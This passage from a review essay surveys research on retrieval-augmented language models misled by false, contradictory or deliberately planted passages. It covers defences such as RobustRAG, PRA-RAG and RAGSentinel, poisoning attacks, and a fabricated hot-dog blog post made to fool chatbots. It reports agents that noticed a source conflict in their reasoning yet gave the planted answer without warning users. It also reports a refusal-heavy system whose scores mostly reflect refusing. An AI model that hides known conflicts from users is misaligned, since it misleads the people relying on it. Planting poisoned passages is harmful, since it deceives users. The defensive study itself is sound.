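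Liu and colleagues count this as a success. The user is better off if a wrong answer comes with low confidence, but the correct answer was in the prompt and the model deliberately ignored it. They acknowledge that a contradictory passage may be right and that the model's memory may be out of date. They argue that the model often can't tell which source to trust, and that they are aiming for well-calibrated confidence rather than the best possible answer.

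This defence is weakest for recent news and private documents, which the model's memory doesn't cover. The rule also makes true information easy to suppress, because one false page on the same subject is enough to make the model disregard an accurate one. Memory is also poorly calibrated. Before training, the four models had a mean ECE of 0.59 without any passages, compared with 0.46 with keyword search. The study didn't test less drastic rules, such as having the model report the competing answers and their sources.

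The conflict rule seems to improve calibration. The researchers replaced Llama's ordinary responses with NOVA's only for questions where at least two passages suggested an answer. This lowered ECE from 0.411 to 0.336, more than the same swap did for questions where one passage or none suggested an answer. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the swap helped most when no passage suggested an answer.

NOVA has no defence against a false passage that nothing contradicts. Its prompt instructs the model to answer from the passage if exactly one passage states an answer, even if that answer is wrong. In the song example, if the search returned both the gold passage and an invented page naming *Smokey and the Bandit II*, the model would fall back on its memory. If the search returned only the invented page, the model would answer from that page. The training data didn't cover this case, since every group with a counterfactual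 passage also had a gold one.

### Rejecting the whole set

In NOVA, the model that writes the answer also assesses the passages. Won, An and Lee (2026), in *Sieve and Sage*, give part of that job to a separate classifier. Their 149-million-parameter "Sieve" takes the question and five passages and estimates whether any passage is misleading. If it flags one, the system refuses to answer. Otherwise the passages go to the "Sage", a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, which either answers or declines for lack of evidence.

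The Sieve is meant to reject a set of passages even when it contains the gold passage. If the question is which building is the world's tallest, one type of distractor says Taipei 101 is, another says the Burj Khalifa is not, and a third makes a similar statement about a different subject. The researchers trained the Sieve on only 814 passage sets, with distractors of the first type alone, but it also learned to recognise the other two.

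The paper's largest reported gain in accuracy over an untrained model is 69.4 percentage points, from 10.2% to 79.6%, on 226 passage sets for Natural Questions.

| Outcome | Untrained model | Sieve and Sage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 18 | 39 |
| Refusal where the test called for one | 8 | 139 |
| Wrong answer, or any answer where the test called for a refusal | 200 | 41 |
| Refusal where the test called for an answer | 0 | 7 |

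The test called for a refusal on 175 of the 226 sets. In 49 of these, the passages lacked the answer, but the other 126 contained a gold passage along with a distractor. Of the 152 additional successes, 131 were refusals. A program that refused every question would have scored 175 out of 226, or 77.4%, while Sieve and Sage scored 178, or 78.8%. On each of the paper's other seven test sets, refusing everything would have beaten Sieve and Sage. (The published accuracy figures differ somewhat from these counts, apparently because they also consider the reason for a refusal.)

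The scoring also penalises a model for answering correctly despite a distractor. In a separate test on 327 questions, an untrained model answered 32.4% correctly when the passages supported the answer, and 24.5% after the researchers added a contradiction. With a passage that denied the correct answer, accuracy rose to 54.7%, probably because the denial repeated that answer. The main test would count correct answers given despite a contradiction or denial as failures.

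The 69.4 points therefore mostly measure how well the system follows a policy of refusing when sources disagree. That policy may be right for a question about a drug dose, where a wrong answer could do serious harm, but it makes less sense when the gold passage is easy to recognise. On the 51 sets that called for an answer, the number of correct answers rose from 18 to 39. That improvement doesn't depend on the policy, although a rival model trained to abstain got 42.

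Won and colleagues also tested a more useful response to a rejected set. The system removes each of the five passages in turn, runs the Sieve again and passes a clean set to the Sage. Accuracy on the rejected sets reached 87% for Natural Questions and 94% for a dataset of news questions. This method keeps the gold passage, but it works only if there is a single distractor, since removing one of two would leave the other.

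The researchers also fine-tuned a Llama model to handle both kinds of refusal without a separate classifier. It scored 79.2% on a larger set of Natural Questions, where Sieve and Sage scored 63.8%. The Sieve was trained on sets of five passages, and the system's accuracy on the 226 questions fell from 79.6% to about 66% with three or seven. The system took about half as long as the rival model trained to abstain, but roughly five times as long as the untrained model.

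The paper's definitions leave out some important cases. A passage that lacks the correct answer and does not support it counts as harmless unless someone has built it to mislead. By that standard, the passage with the later *One Piece* broadcast date would probably count as harmless, although it misled all seven models that Amiraz and colleagues tested. A set of only false passages fits none of the categories, because a "distracted" set must include a gold passage.

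### Misleading questions

A question with a false premise can attract misleading passages. In *Beyond Semantic Relevance*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks how shark cartilage stops tumours. A retriever may return pages claiming that it does. Their system uses a small critic to rank passages by how well they would keep a model from being misled.

To train the critic, the researchers rewrote each question in several ways, adding a false belief or an irrelevant remark. One rewritten question is "Steve Jobs still runs Apple today, who's the CEO?" A larger model then answered every version using one passage at a time. The passage's score is the share of versions that the model answered correctly:

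**score(passage) = correct answers / number of rewritten questions**

The critic learns to predict this score from the text, and the system declines to answer if no passage scores high enough. The score is closer to what a user needs than a relevance score, since it rewards passages that can correct a mistake. But when the system is in use, the critic receives only the question and the passage, so it could give a high score to a false page that is confidently written.

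### A guarantee about keeping passages

*Principled Context Engineering for RAG* (Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to delete individual snippets before the model reads them, which is less drastic than refusing to answer because of one bad passage. The method cuts the retrieved documents into snippets of about 500 characters and scores each one's relevance to the question, using either embeddings or GPT-4o. The threshold for keeping a snippet comes from calibration snippets that a language model has labelled as relevant.

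The formula for the threshold is the one that Mohri and Hashimoto used for claims, applied to the scores of the relevant snippets. If new snippets are exchangeable with the calibration ones,

**P(snippet is kept | snippet is relevant) ≥ 1 − α**

This guarantee limits the chance of losing something relevant, unlike the claim filter's, which limits the chance that something false gets through. It does not limit how much bad text remains, so even a filter that assigned scores at random would satisfy it by keeping about 90% of everything.

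The table shows results on NeuCLIR, a collection of research questions. Answer quality is an F1 score based on facts human assessors expected to see. It was 0.69 without filtering.

| Target share of relevant snippets kept | Embeddings: quality | Embeddings: text removed | GPT-4o: quality | GPT-4o: text removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.72 | 22.2% | 0.71 | 46.5% |
| 90% | 0.70 | 35.0% | 0.70 | 58.0% |
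| 80% | 0.68 | 52.8% | 0.68 | 57.8% |

The gains in quality are statistically significant at the two higher targets, but small. The main benefit is a shorter prompt. Always keeping the top 30 snippets removed 30% of the text but retained only 76% of the relevant snippets. A fixed similarity cut-off of 0.50, chosen without calibration, removed 35% and also retained an average of 76%, but the share retained varied widely from question to question. Scoring with embeddings takes little compute, while GPT-4o has to rate every snippet.

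A false passage can still be highly relevant to the question. A page that names the wrong film for a song, for example, should score well. The labelling model might mark it as relevant too, because it is instructed to judge whether a snippet supports the query, not whether it is true. In that case, the guarantee would apply to keeping the false page.

The guarantee is also an average over snippets, so questions with many relevant snippets count more. If an answer appears in only one snippet, and that snippet is typical of the relevant ones, a 90% target still allows up to a 10% chance of deleting it.

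### Answering from each passage separately

All of these systems put several passages in the same prompt, where one bad passage can affect how the model uses the others. In RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model answers from each passage separately, so a false passage can corrupt only its own answer. The system then combines the answers, for example by looking for keywords they have in common.

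The basic guarantee is easy to derive for a simple vote. Suppose g passages lead to the correct answer and r lead to the most common wrong one. If someone replaces b of the passages, the worst outcome is that the correct answer loses b votes and the wrong one gains b. The correct answer still wins if

**g − b > r + b, or b < (g − r) / 2**

If seven of ten passages give the correct answer and the others give none, the vote can withstand any three replacements. If only one passage gives the correct answer, the vote can't withstand even one. Even when that passage stays in the set, one false passage creates a tie and two outvote it. If the only passage with an answer is false, as with the invented story about hot dogs, the vote returns the false answer.

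Answering from each passage separately takes more time. In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured about 3.2 seconds per question from Natural Questions for RobustRAG and 0.5 seconds for ordinary RAG. RobustRAG also lowered accuracy on clean passages from HotpotQA by 16 to 21 points in the three models they tested. HotpotQA questions usually require facts from more than one passage, and a model given one passage at a time can't connect them. But in *PRA-RAG*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a smaller loss of 11 points with one model and a slight gain with another, so the effect on accuracy depends on the setup.

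### Looking for agreement between embeddings

PRA-RAG and RAGSentinel both look for agreement among the passages' embeddings, so the language model has to write only one answer. Both were designed to counter deliberate poisoning, in which someone plants false pages for the retriever to find.

In its main tests, PRA-RAG retrieves eight passages and forms all 56 possible groups of three. It represents each group by joining the embeddings of its passages and measures the angle between every pair of groups. For each group, it finds the smallest angle that includes more than half of all the groups, then picks the group for which this angle is smallest, which is near the centre of the majority. It averages the embeddings of the three passages in that group, weighted by their similarity to the question, and gives the result to the language model.

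The certificate limits how far bad passages can shift the selected representation:

**angle(result without bad passages, result with bad passages) ≤ 2R**

R is an angle large enough to cover a majority of the groups even after the change. Finding the exact centre takes too much computation, so the practical version uses an approximation and a limit of 3R. For the certificate to apply, the groups made up entirely of clean passages must outnumber the rest:

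**C(K − b, n) > ½ · C(K, n)**

K is the number of passages, b the number of bad ones, n the group size, and C(K, n) the number of ways to choose n passages from K. With eight passages and groups of three, one bad passage leaves 35 of the 56 groups clean, which is a majority. Two bad passages leave only 20 clean groups, which is less than half. The certificate therefore covers one bad passage in eight, or 12.5%. The main tests used a poisoning rate of 20%, or 1.6 passages in eight, so the certificate did not cover any test with two bad passages.

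Tan and colleagues found that larger groups tightened the limit when one of twelve passages was bad. But with twelve passages, increasing the group size from three to four reduces the number of bad passages the certificate can tolerate from two to one.

The certificate also gives no direct guarantee that the answer is correct. The average limits in the tests with planted passages ranged from 0.84 to 2.34 radians, or about 48 to 134 degrees. At 90 degrees, two embeddings have a cosine similarity of zero. For the model Vicuna-7B, every average limit was above 90 degrees, so the certificate allowed the selected text to change almost completely. The method worked much better in practice than the certificate can prove, with Vicuna giving the planted answer at most 4% of the time.

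With Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, planted passages lowered ordinary RAG's accuracy from 61% to 26%, and the model gave the planted answer 46% of the time. PRA-RAG restored accuracy to 62% and cut the rate of planted answers to 1%. When the passages were clean, PRA-RAG lowered Mistral's accuracy on the same questions by only 1 point, but it lowered Vicuna's by 14.

### Removing outliers

RAGSentinel uses a separate encoder to measure how each passage changes the internal representation of the question. If h₀ is the encoder's state after reading the question alone and hᵢ its state after also reading passage i, the change is

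**δᵢ = hᵢ − h₀**

RAGSentinel limits unusually large changes and subtracts the average change, since all the passages share a topic. It then finds the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the adjusted changes. Unlike an average, this point stays fairly stable when a minority of the passages are extreme. RAGSentinel ranks the passages by their direction relative to the median and to their nearest neighbours, removes the outliers, and gives at most half of the original passages to the language model.

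The theorem gives a stronger guarantee than PRA-RAG's. Under its assumptions, with ten retrieved passages, the model receives exactly five, and none of them is bad. It assumes that bad passages make up less than half of the set, that clean ones cluster together, and that every bad passage is clearly separated from every clean one. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that false passages may not always be separated in this way. The theorem gives conditions under which the method works, but a developer can't use it to certify the answer to a particular question, because checking the separation condition requires knowing which passages are false.

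The table gives the largest number of bad passages that each certificate could allow.

| Passages retrieved | PRA-RAG, groups of three | RAGSentinel |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 3 |
| 12 | 2 | 5 |
| 16 | 3 | 7 |

RAGSentinel's figures are optimistic because the clustering condition becomes stricter as bad passages are added. For the defence to work with ten passages, the clean ones must be four times as tightly clustered when four are bad as when one is. In tests, Mistral-7B gave planted answers less than 14% of the time when up to two of the ten passages were bad. When four or more were bad, planted answers could outnumber correct ones.

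The results for Llama-3.1-8B show what the protection costs. The figures are percentages, and the attacks planted one false passage among ten.

| Questions | Accuracy, clean: ordinary RAG | Accuracy, clean: RAGSentinel | Accuracy, attacked: ordinary RAG | Accuracy, attacked: RAGSentinel | Planted answers: ordinary RAG | Planted answers: RAGSentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 78 | 71 | 56 | 68 | 38 | 3 |
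| HotpotQA | 76 | 61 | 43 | 60 | 51 | 6 |
| MS-MARCO | 86 | 72 | 60 | 71 | 32 | 5 |

RAGSentinel nearly eliminated the planted answers, but it lowered this model's accuracy by 7 to 15 points on clean passages. On accuracy alone, it would be worth using only if planted passages affected more than about 37% of the Natural Questions items, 47% of HotpotQA or 56% of MS-MARCO. Mistral lost at most 5 points on clean passages, so the case for using RAGSentinel with that model is much stronger. Each test used only 100 questions, so these thresholds are rough. A developer might also accept lower accuracy to avoid giving users planted answers.

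RAGSentinel took about one second per question, roughly twice as long as ordinary RAG and a third as long as RobustRAG. In Tan and colleagues' separate timings, PRA-RAG took about six seconds and RobustRAG about 26.

### When only one passage has the answer

Methods based on agreement work best when several passages contain the answer. The main experiments on PRA-RAG and RAGSentinel do not isolate questions with only one gold passage, but the number of passages each method keeps gives a rough idea of how often that passage would be lost. PRA-RAG keeps three passages out of eight, so if it chose at random, it would keep a single gold passage 37.5% of the time. RAGSentinel keeps at most five out of ten, so the same assumption gives a chance of at most 50%.

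The true figures could be higher or lower. A gold passage may resemble the others because it covers the same topic, or it may be the outlier because it alone gives a specific answer while the rest are related but insufficient. Standard question sets probably understate this problem, because well-known facts tend to appear on many pages and the model may remember them anyway. By contrast, a company's files may mention a contract's end date only once.

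Agreement can also mislead when there are many passages. If six websites copy the same wrong date from one another and two give the right one, both methods would tend to keep the majority's wrong date and discard the correct one, even if no one planned an attack.

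## Late 2026: whether newer models are still misled

Most of these defences reduce accuracy somewhat when the passages are good, so it would help if newer models could do without them. This may happen, because models are less likely to be misled by a false passage when they can already answer the question correctly, and stronger models can answer more questions. But better retrievers also find wrong passages that match the question more closely, and longer prompts can hold more of them.

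### Five models and a corrupted knowledge base

In *RAGSTRESS*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) tested five models on 700 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They turned each of the exam's 14,042 test questions into a short reference article that states the correct answer. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, then wrote twelve corrupted versions of each article, using four kinds of corruption at three levels of severity.

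| Corruption | What happens to the article |
|---|---|
| Factual | It gives a wrong option as the answer |
| Contradiction | It keeps the correct answer but adds a statement that another option is right |
| Numeric typo | A number in the correct answer has a misprint, but the answer's letter is unchanged |
| Relevance poisoning | It keeps the correct answer but gains two or three off-topic sentences |

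The retriever supplied five articles per question. It searched only articles of one kind and one severity at a time, so in the factual condition the prompt contained no sound article on the question. The prompt was neutral and didn't tell the models to look for errors. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three severities. For the last column, the retriever searched all versions together.

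| Model | No retrieval | Clean | Factual | Contradiction | Typo | Off-topic | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 99.7 | 74.7 | 89.2 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 95.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7 | 99.4 | 52.2 | 51.0 | 92.2 | 98.2 | 82.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1 | 99.9 | 50.4 | 65.0 | 95.2 | 98.9 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1 | 100.0 | 29.9 | 42.1 | 92.5 | 99.0 | 81.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 | 98.6 | 27.2 | 31.7 | 88.6 | 94.0 | 74.7 |

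With clean articles, all five models scored almost the same, so testing only with good documents can't show which models are easy to mislead. Factual corruption lowered scores most for every model except Sonnet 4, which did slightly worse with contradictions. Typos and off-topic sentences did much less harm, as expected, since the article still gives the right answer.

Opus 4.6 was the most robust. Its score fell 25 points from clean to factually corrupted articles, while the other models' scores fell by 47 to 71. Knowledge alone doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen3-32B scored higher than Opus 4.6 without retrieval but less than half as high as Opus 4.6 with factually corrupted articles. Qwen3-32B evidently could answer many questions correctly from memory but got them wrong when given the corrupted articles. Opus 4.6 is newer than Sonnet 4, which suggests progress at Anthropic,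 but five models are too few to separate the effect of a model's age from the effects of its size and training.

Even Opus 4.6 did slightly worse with factually corrupted articles than with none. The true gap may be larger, because the scoring program took the first A, B, C or D in each reply as the answer and could have picked the wrong letter from replies that began with an explanation. Such errors might explain why Opus 4.6 scored 8 points below the older Sonnet 4 without retrieval. They can't have been common when the prompt contained articles, since scores with uncorrupted articles are close to 100%.

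Severity made little difference in the factual articles. The wrong answer was the most tempting option in the "subtle" articles and a clearly inferior one in the "obvious" articles, yet no model's score varied by more than 3 points across the three levels. In ClashEval, by contrast, answers further from the truth misled models less often. A model may have less reason to consider plausibility when an article says which option is correct, as an answer key does. With contradictions, four of the five models did worst at the middle level. Sonnet 4, for example, scored 41.1% there and about 56% at the other two. No person checked the severity levels, so this dip may only reflect how Claude 3 Haiku wrote the text.

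The mixed condition most resembles a neglected company database. Opus 4.6 scored 95.0% even though about 79% of the retrieved articles were corrupted. That score is less impressive given that only three of the thirteen versions of each article give only the wrong answer. Seven give only the correct letter, and the three contradictory versions give both. Even so, Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-32B scored lower with this mixture than with no retrieval.

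### Agents that can search again

A model that runs its own searches could in principle notice a suspicious result and look for a better one. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this on 418 factual questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna rewrote real search results to support a false answer. In the main condition, the false answer had once been correct or was easy to confuse with the right one, such as naming Olaf Scholz as Germany's current chancellor.

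The table shows how often selected models gave the planted answer, first on all questions and then on those they could answer without searching. The last row comes from a smaller set of questions.

| Model | All questions (%) | Questions it could answer alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 83.4 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 81.9 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 63.1 | 38.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 75.7 | 66.4 |
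| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 57.7 | 44.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 41.1 | 21.3 |
| GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.6 | About 50 | 33–40 |

The Qwen models clearly improved when they reasoned before answering, and the stronger models generally did better than the small ones. But the four leading models in the last row still replaced a correct answer with a false one on at least a third of the questions they could answer on their own.

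Some models gave the planted false answer even when their reasoning mentioned the problem. Qwen3-235B with reasoning enabled gave the planted answer in 670 runs. Its reasoning mentioned a conflict in 59% of those runs and the correct answer in 29%, but none of the final answers included a warning to the user.

The models adopted absurd answers less often than plausible ones. On average, the fourteen models in the main test adopted 68.0% of plausible answers, 36.9% of invented names and impossible numbers, and 12.6% of answers taken from an unrelated question (for example, that the German chancellor is "11").

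This test is harsher than ordinary web search. The edited results omitted the correct answer but kept the original sites' domains, so an agent that searched again found more apparently reputable pages with the same error. It is often sensible for an agent to trust such pages over what it learned in training, particularly for facts that change, but this is harder to defend when the fact can't change. Before searching, all fourteen models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II afterwards.

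Instructions helped a little. Telling six of the models to verify conflicting results with more tool calls lowered average adoption from 75.4% to 70.0%, without reducing accuracy when the results were sound. Telling them to compare results with their own knowledge lowered adoption to 67.6%, but also lowered accuracy on sound results by about 3 points. Lai and Huang's "Verify" prompt had the opposite effect, but it also told models to rely mainly on the passage. Yang, Song and colleagues further trained three models on examples of resistance, which lowered adoption by at most 4.7 points.

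When the six models received the same kind of false information as background text in the prompt, as in ordinary RAG, adoption rose to 82.7%. The weakness therefore isn't specific to agents.

Search may add little even when nobody tampers with it. In *WildSEEK* (2026), turning on search raised GPT-5.4's factuality score by 0.006 and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 0.026.

### The right record next to the wrong one

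Distractors in a company's files are often accurate documents from another year. *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval* (Sugue, 2026) describes a November 2026 study in which the AI company Seekr asked two models 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Statements in the prompt | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
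| The correct one only | 95.0 | 92.5 |
| The correct one and similar ones from other years | 85.0 | 87.5 |
| Results of a search across all statements (answered questions only) | 37.1 | 30.4 |

Similar statements lowered accuracy even though the correct one was also in the prompt. Llama answered eight fewer questions correctly and Qwen four fewer, but a net change of four out of 80 could easily be chance. The Llama result is more convincing, and Amiraz and colleagues also found that a hard distractor hurt the same model.

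The much larger drop in the last row came mostly from the search, which often selected the wrong record. Near-identical statements are hard for a retriever to tell apart, so in this setting improving the search would help far more than making the model more careful.

Seekr has a commercial interest in these findings. It identified the errors in the second row through attribution, which traces an answer to the source that influenced it. On its blog, Seekr tells companies not to wait for better models and recommends "visibility into every influence on every output". Both tested models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about newer ones.

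*FinanceComplexQA* (2026) describes models making similar mistakes with other financial documents. They found the right table but read the wrong row, or found a paragraph about the right company but missed the period it covered.

In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this kind of error. For each of 400 difficult questions, GPT-5.4 wrote a closely related question with a different answer, and the researchers added documents that answered the related question correctly. One question asks for the official winner of the Best Picture award, and the added document names the film initially announced. The added documents contain nothing false, so checking sources for misinformation won't catch them.

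Across twelve combinations of model and question set, the added documents lowered accuracy by an average of 5.9 points. On one question set, Tongyi DeepResearch, an open search agent, fell from 69.3% to 52.0%, while Gemini 3 Flash fell from 74.3% to 71.0%. Snippets from the added documents appeared in both agents' search results every time the researchers checked. Tongyi opened at least one of the documents in 74 of 100 runs and Gemini in 2, so Gemini's accuracy may have fallen less partly because it chose better what to read.

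The related facts sometimes helped. On another set, they raised Gemini's accuracy from 43.0% to 52.3%, and in at least one case Gemini used the neighbouring answer as a clue. Telling GPT-5 mini to check exactly what each piece of evidence supports made it give the neighbouring answer less often (14.3%, down from 20.7%), but its accuracy with the added documents barely changed, from 52.0% to 53.7%.

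### Longer prompts

A developer whose model can read hundreds of pages at once might include everything the search finds and rely on the model to pick out what is relevant. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) tested this with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Each prompt contained one gold passage mixed with harmless text and hard distractors, which in this study are related Wikipedia passages that don't contain the answer.

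Accuracy fell steeply as the share of distractors rose from zero to 10%, then much more slowly. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B suffered 58% of its total loss within that first 10%. The researchers explain this by the way passages compete for a model's attention. In a long prompt, approximately,

**attention on the gold passage ∝ 1 / (1 + p(ρ − 1))**

Here p is the share of hard distractors, and ρ is how many times more attention a hard distractor draws than harmless text of the same length. If ρ is 30, replacing 10% of the harmless text with hard distractors reduces the attention on the gold passage by 74%, and replacing all of it reduces that attention by 97%. The first distractors therefore cause most of the loss, and removing only some of the distractors restores little attention. In the experiments, filtering helped mainly by making the prompt shorter.

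The title slightly overstates the result. The passages were about 100 to 150 tokens long, so 10% of a 128,000-token prompt is roughly 100 distractors, more than the title's "drop" suggests. The three models in the main graphs also had at most 80 billion parameters.

Long contexts can affect a model's judgement even when the added text is irrelevant. Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, had models make investment judgements about a company and increased the amount of unrelated text from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. The models could still find a risk disclosure when asked for it, but it stopped having any measurable influence on their judgements. In more capable models, this happened only at greater lengths. Restating the disclosure next to the decision restored its influence.

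*Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that reasoning models write significantly shorter reasoning when a prompt includes irrelevant material, and that prompting and fine-tuning did little to make them more robust. Shorter reasoning could weaken the protection that reasoning gave the Qwen agents, though those agents worked with search results rather than very long prompts.

Results of this kind are sensitive to the choice of questions. Gabín, Pérez and Parapar (2026), in *Lost in the Evidence?*, repeated experiments on passage order with many samples of questions and found that small samples could hide or exaggerate the effect, which is a reason to treat Seekr's results on 80 questions with caution. They also found that when a real retriever chose the passages, the effects of order and prompt length depended strongly on the model and the quality of the search, and conclusions from idealised tests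 didn't always carry over. RAGSTRESS has a larger sample than Seekr, but its retrieval is highly idealised because its articles were written around the test questions.

### A contest that never took place

The false blog post about hot dogs that ChatGPT and Google's systems repeated is a useful example because its author has explained how he made it. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Thomas Germain describes posting an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website, which gets little traffic. He ranked himself first, followed by some real reporters who had agreed to take part and some invented ones. According to Futurism, he based the ranking on the 2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship, which doesn't exist.

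In a sense the search worked, because it found a page that answered the question. Presumably no other page covered the subject, so nothing contradicted Germain's article, and the models had no answer of their own to compare it with. Stronger memory wouldn't have helped, but a model could still have doubted a surprising claim on one little-known site. Claude apparently did, but one question is little evidence of how often it would.

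### The newest models

Few of these experiments include the strongest models available in late 2026. *Era by Eon* (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and four weaker models on eight questions about company documents. For one question, the documents contained conflicting amounts. Fable 5.1 answered it correctly in all six runs and GPT-6 Astra in one of six, while the four weaker models failed in all 24 of their runs. This is encouraging for Fable 5.1, but six runs on one question mainly test consistency. The benchmark also shares its name with one of the two agent programs it compares.

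*TreasuryQA Bench* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon on scanned Treasury records, and they succeeded in 64.8% and 60.0% of their attempts. Most failures were wrong numbers, often off by one digit, so the benchmark tests reading scans more than resisting distractors. However, agents tended to report the printed figure even when their own check contradicted it, much as the Qwen agents repeated search results they had questioned. The researchers work for Veris AI, which built part of the test environment, and released the benchmark with the company whose scan-reading software every agent used.

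None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, and the Gemini 4 result doesn't measure resistance to false passages. Among models with results from a controlled test of planted false answers, the most recent are those Yang, Song and colleagues examined, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5.
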